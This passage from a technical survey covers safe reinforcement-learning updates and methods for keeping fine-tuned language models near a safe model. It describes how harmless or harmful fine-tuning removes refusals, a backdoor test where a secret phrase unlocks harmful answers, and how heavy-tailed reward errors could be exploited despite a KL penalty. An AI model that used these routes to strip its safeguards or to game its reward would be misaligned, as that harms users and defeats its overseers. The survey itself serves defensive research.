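The guarantee also applies to each update separately. At δ = 0.05, a run of 100 updates could include about five that lower the return. Keeping the chance of any such failure below 5% over the whole run requires δ = 0.0005, which makes every batch 100 times larger. The proof also relies on an error estimate that assumes a batch size fixed in advance, but the algorithm keeps adding episodes until ĝ looks large enough, which favours overestimates.

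Papini and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need too much data, and they leave experiments to future work. The two policy classes they work through both use fixed features. A network that learns its features can break the smoothing condition. For example, if the output ab of the two-layer network with weights a and b sets the action, the gradient with respect to a grows with b, so no constant ψ covers all parameters. Papini and colleagues suggest estimating L from data, but a developer who did so would lose the guarantee.

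### The approximations behind TRPO and PPO

In 2015, Schulman and colleagues extended the improvement bound to any pair of policies. Their penalty is 4εγ/(1 − γ)² times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, where ε is now the largest size of any advantage. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the algorithm they built from it, makes several approximations:

- It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence, often around 0.01.
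- It limits the average divergence over sampled states instead of the largest.
- It computes the step from a linear estimate of the gain and the Fisher matrix's estimate of the divergence.
- It estimates all these quantities from a finite batch of episodes.

The fixed limit alone can put TRPO far outside the range where the bound is useful. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty for a divergence of 0.01 is 396, while the largest gain the advantages could predict is 100. The bound therefore can't rule out a large fall in return. Papini and colleagues call TRPO very efficient but conclude that it "cannot be considered safe".

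Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a further approximation of TRPO. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and moving that ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 does not improve its objective. If a token with positive advantage had probability 0.1, raising it above 0.12 would bring no further improvement. However, updates that favour other tokens can still raise it above 0.12, because all tokens share the same parameters. PPO has worked very well in games and simulated robotics, but Papini and colleagues describe it as even further from the original guarantees.

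### Constraints on harm

Even a perfect guarantee that the return never falls would not necessarily limit harm. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and loses 5 for each collision. If it goes from delivering 10 parcels with no collisions to delivering 20 with one collision, its return rises from 10 to 15. Every update could therefore improve the return while collisions became more common.

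Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm with a signal separate from reward, called a cost, and requires the expected discounted total cost J_C to stay at or below a limit d. The best-known method is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO maximises the predicted gain in return, subject to limits of d on the predicted cost and δ on the average KL divergence from the previous policy.

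The predicted cost can be wrong for the same reason as the predicted gain, since the new policy visits different states. If CPO solves its update problem exactly, then

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest size of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1, the permitted excess is 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is useless at that setting. Keeping the excess below 1 would require δ to be about 0.000000005.

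Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, enforce safety on the parameters instead. They start from a trusted backup controller and add a neural network that initially outputs zero, so the combined policy begins as safe as the backup. Their method, SCPO, measures safety with a function g(θ) that must stay at or below zero. It allows an update Δθ only if

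g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δθ + (L/2)‖Δθ‖² ≤ 0

This condition keeps g at or below zero after the update, by the same reasoning as in the descent lemma. For example, with one parameter, g = −0.1, a slope of 1 and L = 10, the largest allowed step towards danger is about 0.073. If a gradient step would break the condition, SCPO replaces it with the nearest allowed step, which may be shorter or point in a different direction. It avoids computing ∇g by testing a small set of recent updates and searching only among their combinations.

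If every update satisfies the condition, the policy stays safe throughout training, however far it moves. This guarantee depends on knowing L. Cao and Borrelli estimate L from observed changes in g, acknowledge that their estimate may be too low, and increase it when they detect a violation. The guarantee also covers only the situations in which they evaluate g. They tested the method on two small problems, regression with harmful training signals and a simple control task with a malicious expert, and report that it stayed within the limits throughout.

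### Rejecting updates by estimated curvature

Similar limits can stabilise language models trained to reason. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, note that developers usually avoid instability with learning rates of 0.000003 or less and thousands of generated answers per update. This is slow and expensive. Their method, curvature-aware policy optimization (CAPO), allows larger steps by discarding the training tokens most likely to destabilise the model.

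CAPO works with GRPO, a common training method that generates several answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. For a proposed update Δθ, CAPO estimates two quantities:

change in return ≈ ∇J·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

change in policy ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ

H is the Hessian of the return and F is the Fisher matrix. Both are far too large to compute for a whole language model, so Melo and colleagues consider only the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. Even that layer has more than 100 million parameters, so CAPO computes only the matrices' effect along the proposed update, without building the matrices themselves, and ignores tokens with almost no chance of appearing.

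For each token in the training data, CAPO computes the update that token alone would cause. It keeps the token if the estimated change in return lies between a lower and an upper threshold and the estimated change in policy is at most δ_F. It then updates the policy using only the tokens it kept.

Melo and colleagues prove that this rule can guarantee improvement. If each accepted update has a predicted gain of at least ω plus an allowance for curvature, then averaging the accepted updates changes the return by at least

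ω − C√δ_F, where C = 2√2·γε/(1 − γ)²

and ε is the largest size of any advantage. The return therefore cannot fall if ω is at least C√δ_F. The theorem uses the true changes in return and policy, whereas CAPO uses last-layer estimates.

The guarantee is also hard to apply to language models because of its constant, C, so the case for CAPO rests on its experiments. GRPO does not discount later tokens (γ = 1), which makes C infinite. Even with γ = 0.999, ε = 1 and δ_F as small as 0.000001, ω would have to be about 2,800, while the reward for a correct answer is typically 1.

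The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model specialised in mathematics, by rewarding correct answers to a standard set of maths problems. In the aggressive setting, the learning rate was five times higher than usual and the batch 12 times smaller. Models trained with GRPO, its variant Dr.GRPO, and the older policy-gradient method REINFORCE all learned quickly at first, but their accuracy then collapsed to well below the original model's. Training with CAPO remained stable.

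CAPO needed up to 30 times fewer generated answers than GRPO at its usual cautious settings on the training benchmark, and nine times fewer on the average of eight test benchmarks. Much of this speedup came from the aggressive settings, since the other methods also learned faster before they collapsed. CAPO rejected about 8% of tokens at the peak early in training and less than 2% for most of the run. Adding the same rejection rule to Dr.GRPO and REINFORCE also prevented collapse.

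The estimated policy change over whole batches was much larger in the runs that collapsed than in the stable ones, so the last-layer estimate was informative. Melo and colleagues caution that they worked at a small academic scale and that the thresholds may need tuning for each problem. They measured accuracy and stability, but not refusals or other safety properties.

### Higher return and lower risk from one step

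*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives a theorem under which a single update raises the return and lowers a separate measure of the risk of future violations. In its simplest form, for a deterministic policy, this measure is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.9, a collision 20 steps away gives a risk of 0.12, one 10 steps away gives 0.35, and a policy that never collides has a risk of 0. The full version also accounts for how severe each violation is.

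Let u be the direction that raises the return fastest and v the direction that lowers risk fastest. If u·v is negative, the two conflict. The method, cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO), then removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, and combines what remains:

u⁺ = u − (u·v/‖v‖²)v

v⁺ = v − (u·v/‖u‖²)u

d = (‖v‖u⁺ + ‖u‖v⁺)/(‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

For example, let u = (1, 0) and v = (−2, 2). Their sum, (−1, 2), lowers risk but also lowers the return. CCPO computes u⁺ = (0.5, 0.5) and v⁺ = (0, 2), and combines them into d ≈ (0.37, 0.89). This direction has a positive dot product with both u and v, so a short enough step along it improves both objectives.

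The theorem also says how short the step must be. Suppose the return and the risk have smoothness constants L_J and L_R. If u and v conflict but are not exactly opposite, the update ηd raises the return and lowers the risk for every step size

η < min{1/(2L_J), 1/(2L_R)}

The proof combines the descent lemma with the bounds ‖d‖² < 4u·d and ‖d‖² < 4v·d. The curvature penalty on the return is (L_J/2)η²‖d‖², which is less than 2L_Jη²(u·d). The predicted gain, η(u·d), therefore exceeds the penalty when η is below 1/(2L_J). The same calculation works for risk.

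This step-size limit is the same however strongly the directions conflict, but the improvement shrinks as the conflict grows. The improvement is proportional to the squared sine of the angle between u and v, which is 0.5 at 135° and 0.03 at 170°. When the directions are almost opposite, CCPO follows v alone, which lowers risk but also lowers return.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and smooth objectives within a bounded set of parameters. In practice, CCPO estimates both directions from sampled episodes with learned predictors of return and risk, and can use PPO-style clipping for stability. Lowering risk also does not guarantee that it is below a limit, so a policy that starts out dangerous may remain so for many updates. A further theorem shows that risk comes within a chosen tolerance of its minimum after a finite number of updates and stays there, but that minimum may be above zero.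 The theorem also assumes that the risk gradient is small only where risk is close to its minimum, a condition that resembles the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

Hao and colleagues first tested CCPO on a simulated car approaching an obstacle. With CCPO, the car stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, at a cost averaging 1.05% above the optimum. With CPO, it also stopped in time, but the cost averaged 39.44% above the optimum. Three other constrained methods failed to stop the car from at least one position.

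They then used four simulated robot-navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of tests. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation, followed by the return, averaged over five runs and the last 10% of training. PCRPO also projects conflicting gradients but gives them fixed equal weights. FRI learns which states allow the policy to remain safe.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
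|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.91%, 23.72 | 0.48%, 28.61 | 0.30%, 25.06 | 4.49%, 13.86 |
| CPO | 50.17%, 22.37 | 46.89%, 12.68 | 4.79%, 25.67 | 26.12%, 17.70 |
| PCRPO | 42.79%, 22.03 | 11.88%, 24.87 | 16.82%, 8.78 | 6.62%, 15.24 |
| FRI | 4.78%, 18.09 | 6.56%, 30.71 | 8.29%, 10.06 | 83.55%, 25.86 |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and nearly the lowest on PointGoal, but on RacecarGoal it had the lowest return of any method in the table. It still had violations in almost 5% of episodes on two tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO, which limits average cost and does not aim for zero violations. CCPO also differs from the other methods in both its risk measure and how it combines gradients, so these results do not show how much the cone contributes.

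### The KL penalty toward a reference model

The limits in TRPO, PPO and CAPO apply to each update, so the policy can drift away over many updates. Training from human feedback usually adds a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, normally the model before this stage of training. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then maximises

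average reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

GRPO's objective contains the same kind of penalty, but its KL divergence puts the new model first, the reverse of the order used earlier.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response y by e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its reward, and then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 point above all the others becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to them. If its original probability was 0.00001, its new probability is 0.18. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's behaviour only where differences in reward are small compared with β.

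### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A reward model makes mistakes, and developers hope that the KL penalty will stop training from exploiting them. In 2024, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued that the penalty may fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above t is 1/t², and that the highest scores come entirely from errors. A new policy could give responses scoring above 100 million with probability 0.0001 and otherwise behave like the reference model. Those responses would score 200 million on average, raising the policy's average reward by about 20,000 with a KL divergence of only about 0.003. If scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most about 0.07. When scores have heavy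 tails like this, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, even if the responses don't improve.

In this case, the policy's apparent success would be false, but a hard limit on KL divergence would still keep its behaviour close to the reference model's. At a divergence of 0.003, the probability of any kind of response, including refusals, differs between the two models by less than 4 percentage points.

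A penalty does not provide this protection. With β = 1, a policy whose responses always scored above 100 would have a divergence of 9.2, so its reward minus the penalty would exceed 90, compared with an average reward of 2 for the reference model in this example. Raising the minimum score to 1,000 would increase the divergence to only 13.8. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the score, so no fixed β prevents training from favouring these errors.

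Current reward models may not have such tails. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, but warned that future sources of reward might differ. Training may also never find the extreme responses. In the example, the reference model scores above 100 million once in 10¹⁶ responses, which is far too rare to sample directly. Training could still approach these responses gradually if responses with slightly larger errors were common enough to reinforce.

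Developers can also limit the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.003 can raise the average reward by at most 0.04, however the reward errors are distributed. Limiting the reward removes the heavy tail of errors, but the grader can still make ordinary mistakes. If 1% of the reference model's answers wrongly get full marks from the grader, a divergence of 0.1 is enough to raise that share to 8%.

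## Keeping fine-tuning close to a safe model

Supervised fine-tuning usually has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, and Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that it can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single pass through Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised one model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Ten deliberately harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate much further, from 1.8% to 88.8%.

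Later models have the same problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though harmful data still did more damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three audio LLMs on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

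How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 clean news-classification examples, and the model then gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of malicious instructions.

Researchers disagree about why harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety, overly aggressive training settings, and the curvature of the loss. It proposes a fourth, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes harmful requests to refusals. It measures safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which a judge rates the model's answer unsafe. Most work on the subject uses some version of this measure.

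### The safety basin

The main evidence that models near a safe model are also safe comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved a model's parameters in random directions and measured how often it still refused. For each layer i, they drew a random vector dᵢ and scaled it to the length of that layer's own parameters:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖)·‖θᵢ‖

They then tested the model at θ + αd̂ for a range of α values. At α = 0.1, every layer has moved by a tenth of its norm.

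Peng and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, using 80 harmful prompts. When α, the size of the step away from the original weights, was small, the models kept refusing, whether α was positive or negative. Beyond some distance, which varied between models, refusals collapsed abruptly. They call the flat region around the original model the safety basin. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a garbled answer would count as unsafe, but they report that the models still wrote fluently when the attack success rate was high.

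Their VISAGE score summarises the basin as a single number, the average of 100 minus the attack success rate (in per cent) for α drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 along three random directions. It includes only points where the attack success rate is below 100%, so it mainly measures the basin's depth, not its width. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. For an older Mistral model, removing that prompt cut the score from 74 to 21 with the parameters unchanged.

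Peng and colleagues propose using a model's VISAGE score to predict how well its safety will survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two models on harmful examples and tested them on 520 prompts. Llama-2, which had a VISAGE score of 85, reached an attack success rate of 85.2% after ten examples and 95.4% after 100. Vicuna, which scored 73, reached 89.2% and 96.7%. Vicuna's rates were higher, as predicted, but two models are too few to establish a pattern, and Llama-2 had almost no protection despite its higher score.

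The team also plotted checkpoints from the Llama-2 run along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Each epoch moved the model further out, until it left the region where it refused. When they mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the model stayed inside that region and the attack success rate stayed below 2%. They conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the model stays within the basin. Along that line, this is true almost by definition, since the basin there is the set of points where the model still refuses. The conclusion would help a developer only if a basin measured before training, in random directions, showed how far training could safely go.

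### Random directions and training directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues compared how far a basin extends in random directions and in the directions fine-tuning takes. They added independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of Qwen2.5-7B. At σ = 0.01, they had 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the model's safety score unchanged. Noise of that size moves a model with 7 billion parameters a Euclidean distance of about 840.

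Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while moving its parameters a much shorter distance. The team trained the model on harmful data for only ten steps, then measured how it changed along the resulting direction. Its safety collapsed quickly, while its scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. At a learning rate of 0.00002, ten Adam steps would move each parameter by roughly 0.0002 at most, for a total distance of about 17.

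Random noise spreads over billions of directions, so a random displacement of length 840 typically moves the model only 0.01 along any one direction chosen in advance. Suppose refusals fail once the parameters move 0.1 along a particular direction v. Random noise would reveal this only if it moved the model ten times farther along v than is typical, which practically never happens. Training follows a gradient, so it can move the model 0.1 along v within a few steps. Peng and colleagues note that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path of training.

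Premise 2 requires the property to hold throughout a region, including the worst direction. Testing random directions can't establish this, however many of them pass. Chen, Wei and colleagues also searched for the worst direction, and all of the model's measured abilities collapsed at the shortest distance they plotted. The directions of actual fine-tuning lay between the two extremes:

- From Qwen2.5-7B to an official version that its developers had trained further on similar data, safety changed much as it did in random directions.
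- After one pass through Alpaca, the safe region was narrower and its edge steeper.
- After ten steps on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly.

A model's safety score can also stay flat while the model gets closer to failing. Peng and colleagues had found that abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge declined gradually, but Chen, Wei and colleagues found basins for these too. The basins appeared when they marked generated answers right or wrong, but a score based on the probability of the right answer changed smoothly. If a model always gives its most likely response, its probability of refusing can fall from 99% to 51% before any answer changes. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that this threshold effect does not fully explain the basins, because inside them the model often worded its answers differently but still got them right.

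They also prove a bound that covers every direction. It applies to the average score of a model with random noise added to its parameters. Averaging smooths the score, so it changes by at most K = 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance. A sharper version of the theorem is

new average score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(old average score) − ‖Δθ‖/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This supplies the constant K that the m/K bound needs, without assumptions about the network. At σ = 0.003, K is 133. The team showed that Qwen2.5-7B's average safety score at that noise level is at least 0.9, and the bound lets it fall to 0.5 at a distance of only 0.0038. The single Adam step in the earlier example covered 0.84.

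Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest adding noise during pretraining to widen the basin. In a test on a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model, this worked and also reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on Alpaca. But to keep the guaranteed score above 0.5 after even one such Adam step, a 7-billion-parameter model would need to score 0.9 with noise of about 0.65 on every parameter, which is far larger than most of its weights.

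### Limits on distance

The simplest way to limit the distance from the safe model is to interpolate the weights after training. Weight interpolation replaces the fine-tuned parameters θ_ft with θ₀ + λ(θ_ft − θ₀), where θ₀ is the safe model's parameters, so λ = 0.5 halves the distance. It doesn't change the direction of the update, and it undoes some of the task learning along with the damage to safety.

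Lisa, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits distance during training. It alternates between safety examples and the user's data, and in each phase it minimises

L(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where θ_prev is the set of parameters at the end of the previous phase. Because θ_prev moves, this penalty restricts how far apart the phases drift, not the total distance from the starting model.

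Yang and colleagues tested Lisa on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 GSM8K examples, 10% of which they replaced with harmful ones. Lisa cut unsafe answers from 56.0% to 16.0%, but accuracy on the maths problems fell from 23.8% to 19.4%. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) ran a harsher test in *Learning to Stay Safe*, training five models for 20 epochs on 300 examples, all harmful. Attack success was about 97% with ordinary fine-tuning and still 63% to 69% with Lisa.

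### Weighting distance by importance

A plain distance penalty treats every parameter alike. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises movement more for parameters that matter more to the old behaviour:

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix. To protect refusals, a developer would compute it on harmful prompts.

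If the Fisher entries in the two-parameter example are 100 for θ₁ and 0.01 for θ₂, training with λ = 1 settles at about (0.03, 3.96). The important parameter, θ₁, barely changes, while θ₂ moves nearly all the way to its target of 4. The plain penalty with the same λ stopped at (1.5, 2), which changes θ₁ more and θ₂ less.

Like the Fisher formula it comes from, the penalty approximates the KL divergence well only for small parameter changes. This limitation matters most for a model that refuses very reliably. In the earlier model with a single parameter z, a refusal probability of 99.9% gives an F of only 0.001. Lowering z until the model refuses half the time gives a penalty of about 0.024 at λ = 1, whereas the true KL divergence is 0.69. A penalty that seems adequate for small changes may therefore be far too weak to prevent large ones.

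Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and Atari games, not on refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

### Penalising movement away from the alignment direction

Yang and colleagues penalise movement by direction. They take the difference between a safety-trained model and the base model it came from, d = θ_aligned − θ_base, and call it the alignment direction. Their method, AsFT, adds a penalty on the part of the displacement that is perpendicular to d:

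L(θ) + λ‖(I − C)Δθ‖², where C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

C keeps the part of a displacement that lies along d, and I − C keeps the rest.

They based this on measurements of how far a model could move before its safety failed. Llama-2 could move 13 times as far along d as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen-2 could move 44 times as far, and Gemma-2 could move 67 times as far.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned for news classification, using rank-8 LoRA and 1,000 training examples. It includes SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the training data, and Safe LoRA, which projects the weights towards an alignment subspace after training. Accuracy is the average over five contamination levels, from 0% to 20% harmful examples.

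| Method | Unsafe answers, clean data | Unsafe answers, 20% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.4% | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| Lisa | 2.4% | 20.0% | 79.9% |
| SafeInstr | 1.6% | 21.2% | 83.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4% | 20.0% | 81.0% |
| AsFT | 1.6% | 6.0% | 83.8% |

On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, AsFT also cut unsafe answers from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%. On news classification with Llama-3-8B, it cut unsafe answers from 73.6% to 15.2%. These results are for contaminated data; on clean data, ordinary fine-tuning did so little damage that the experiment can't show whether AsFT prevents it.

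It is less clear that the alignment direction, d, explains the results. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to d, with an average cosine of 0.00063. But random directions are also nearly perpendicular to d, with a measured cosine of 0.0085, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate long random displacements. So being perpendicular to d can't be what makes a direction harmful.

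The cosine also suggests that AsFT may be close to a plain distance penalty. If d is a single direction in the whole parameter space, a harmful update has less than a millionth of its squared length along d, and AsFT penalises all the rest. An ablation by Yang and colleagues fits this reading. Unsafe answers stayed common when they penalised movement along d instead, as expected if training hardly moves along d. The resemblance is weaker if C acts on each layer's weight matrix separately, because C then keeps many more directions. If a layer's d is an invertible matrix, C keeps everything and the penalty is zero. The baselines did not include a plain distance penalty of matched strength, which would show how much the direction contributes.

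### A limit that tightens as risk rises

A fixed penalty restricts harmless and harmful examples equally. Goel and colleagues vary it during training according to a risk score s between 0 and 1. The loss at each step is

(1 − β) × training loss + β × KL divergence from the original model

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)s

For example, with β_min = 0.1 and β_max = 0.9, the KL divergence counts one-ninth as much as the training loss on a batch with no apparent risk, and nine times as much on a batch with the highest risk.

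The risk score comes from either a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it starts to answer, or a separate language model that rates the answers for harm. Neither has to run after training.

The next table gives attack success rates from the test with 300 harmful examples and 20 epochs. The fixed limit is constrained fine-tuning, a method by Qi and colleagues that restricts how far the model's output probabilities can move.

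| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed limit | Adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

The adaptive limit kept every model close to its original rate. The fixed limit also prevented most of the damage, and did about as well as the adaptive one on the two Llama models. Every example in this test was harmful, so there was no useful task to learn and a method could succeed just by blocking training. Goel and colleagues report that the models remained competitive on useful tasks (Alpaca and GSM8K). They conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from fixed penalties and is not fundamental.

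The method depends on the risk score detecting the danger. In a backdoor test, the training data taught models to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase was present. With the phrase, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was 91.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 21.0% with the fixed limit and 3.7% with the adaptive one. The adaptive limit helped less when 100 examples taught the model to think of itself as an absolutely obedient agent. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success rose from 3.4% to 22.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 16.0% with the adaptive limit.

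Harmless data is even harder to handle. Maths problems and their answers contain nothing harmful, so both kinds of risk score should be low and the penalty at its weakest. *RefusalGuard* reports that training on them weakens refusals anyway. If so, the adaptive limit may be loosest when the developer has no other warning.

### Whether safety has its own directions

If a model's safety depended on a few known directions in weight space, a developer could block changes along them and allow all others. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they computed how alignment had changed the weights and ranked the directions of that change by how much each contributed to it. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems, harmful answers, or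 a mixture with 20% harmful data, and kept only the part of each update that lay along chosen directions.

Updates along alignment's strongest directions had the largest effects, whether the training data was useful or harmful. The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the mixture. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, and a language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Accuracy | Harmfulness |
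|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Alignment's strongest half of directions | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| A random half of alignment's directions | 0.53 | 1.63 |
| Half the directions of a random matrix | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

Of the three partial updates, the one that kept alignment's strongest directions preserved the most learning, but also the most harmfulness. Removing those directions from the update reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases.

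Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the strongest directions of different updates. If safety had its own region, alignment and harmful training should both change it, in opposite ways, so their updates should share directions. All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the largest overlap was between useful and harmful training. In a fourth experiment, they compared the activations that different prompts produce. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those from harmless maths prompts. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, and that defences based on subspaces are fundamentally limited.

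Goel and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since their linear classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both findings can be true. Suppose activations vary between −100 and 100 along one axis for all prompts, while a second axis is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The strongest direction is the same for both kinds of prompt, so comparing strongest directions shows complete overlap, yet a classifier can separate the prompts perfectly using the second axis. The same could be true of weights. The experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues are strong evidence against defences built on the largest directions of alignment, such as Safe LoRA, but they don't rule out a small direction that matters only for safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* found that fine-tuning audio models suppressed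 refusals, though the models could still detect harmful requests, and concluded that refusal is a separable component.

Protecting the weights responsible for refusals may not be enough to keep a model safe. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues identified about 3% of a model's parameters as critical for safety. Removing them destroyed refusals with little effect on usefulness. But when the team restricted changes to these parameters and fine-tuned the rest of the model, attacks that needed few resources still broke its safety.

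Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even when its safety-critical parameters are frozen. Suppose a model refuses whenever s + u is positive, where s is a safety-critical parameter and u is an ordinary one, and that s starts at 1 and u at 0. Setting s to −1 stops the refusals, which identifies s as critical, while changing u by a small amount has no effect. If a developer freezes s at 1, training can still stop the refusals by moving u to −2. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit every parameter that can offset s, which could be most of the parameters in a deep network.

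## How curvature can carry fine-tuning into unsafe directions

Blocking updates along safety-critical directions only works if training can't drift into those directions later. Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that it can. Even if the first update avoids every sensitive direction, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can turn later updates towards them. An example with only two parameters is enough to show this. However, the published proof doesn't establish the growth law the paper states, and the paper's experiments don't measure that law.

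### Why random updates look harmless

The sensitive subspace is the small set of directions in which moving the parameters changes safety behaviour most. Springer and colleagues define it as the top d eigenvectors of F, the Fisher matrix computed on safety prompts.

The squared components of a random unit vector in n dimensions add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the expected share of its squared length inside a d-dimensional sensitive subspace is d/n. With 7 billion parameters and 70 sensitive directions, that share is 10⁻⁸, so a random displacement of length 0.1 typically moves the model only 0.00001 within the subspace. If each sensitive direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and all the others have zero, the expected KL divergence is about 0.000000005. A displacement of the same length entirely inside the subspace would give 0.5.

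Real fine-tuning often does far more damage than this, and the damage varies with the task. Springer and colleagues conclude that updates are not random. But this evidence doesn't show that curvature is the cause, because a gradient that overlapped with the sensitive subspace from the first step would have the same effect. Their theorem covers the less obvious case where there is almost no overlap at the start.

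### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting model, H the Hessian of that loss, and P the projection onto the sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** the top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first update almost misses the sensitive subspace.
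3. **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ. The factor F^½ weights each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The vector Hg describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move along it. Under gradient flow, the parameters move with velocity −g(θ). Differentiating again gives their acceleration, −H(−g) = Hg, so after a short time t

θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

Here t is roughly the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If Pg is zero, the first term contributes nothing inside the sensitive subspace, and the second moves the model a Fisher-weighted distance of at least ½γt². The Fisher formula takes half the square of that distance, so

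safety loss ≈ ½(½γt²)² = ⅛γ²t⁴

If this held, doubling the training time would multiply the safety loss by 16, compared with 4 if the gradient overlapped with the subspace from the start. A test after a tenth of the run would show only a ten-thousandth of the final safety loss.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose the safety loss is 50y², so only y is sensitive and its Fisher eigenvalue is 100. The fine-tuning loss is

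f(x, y) = ½(x − 1)² + ½(y − x)²

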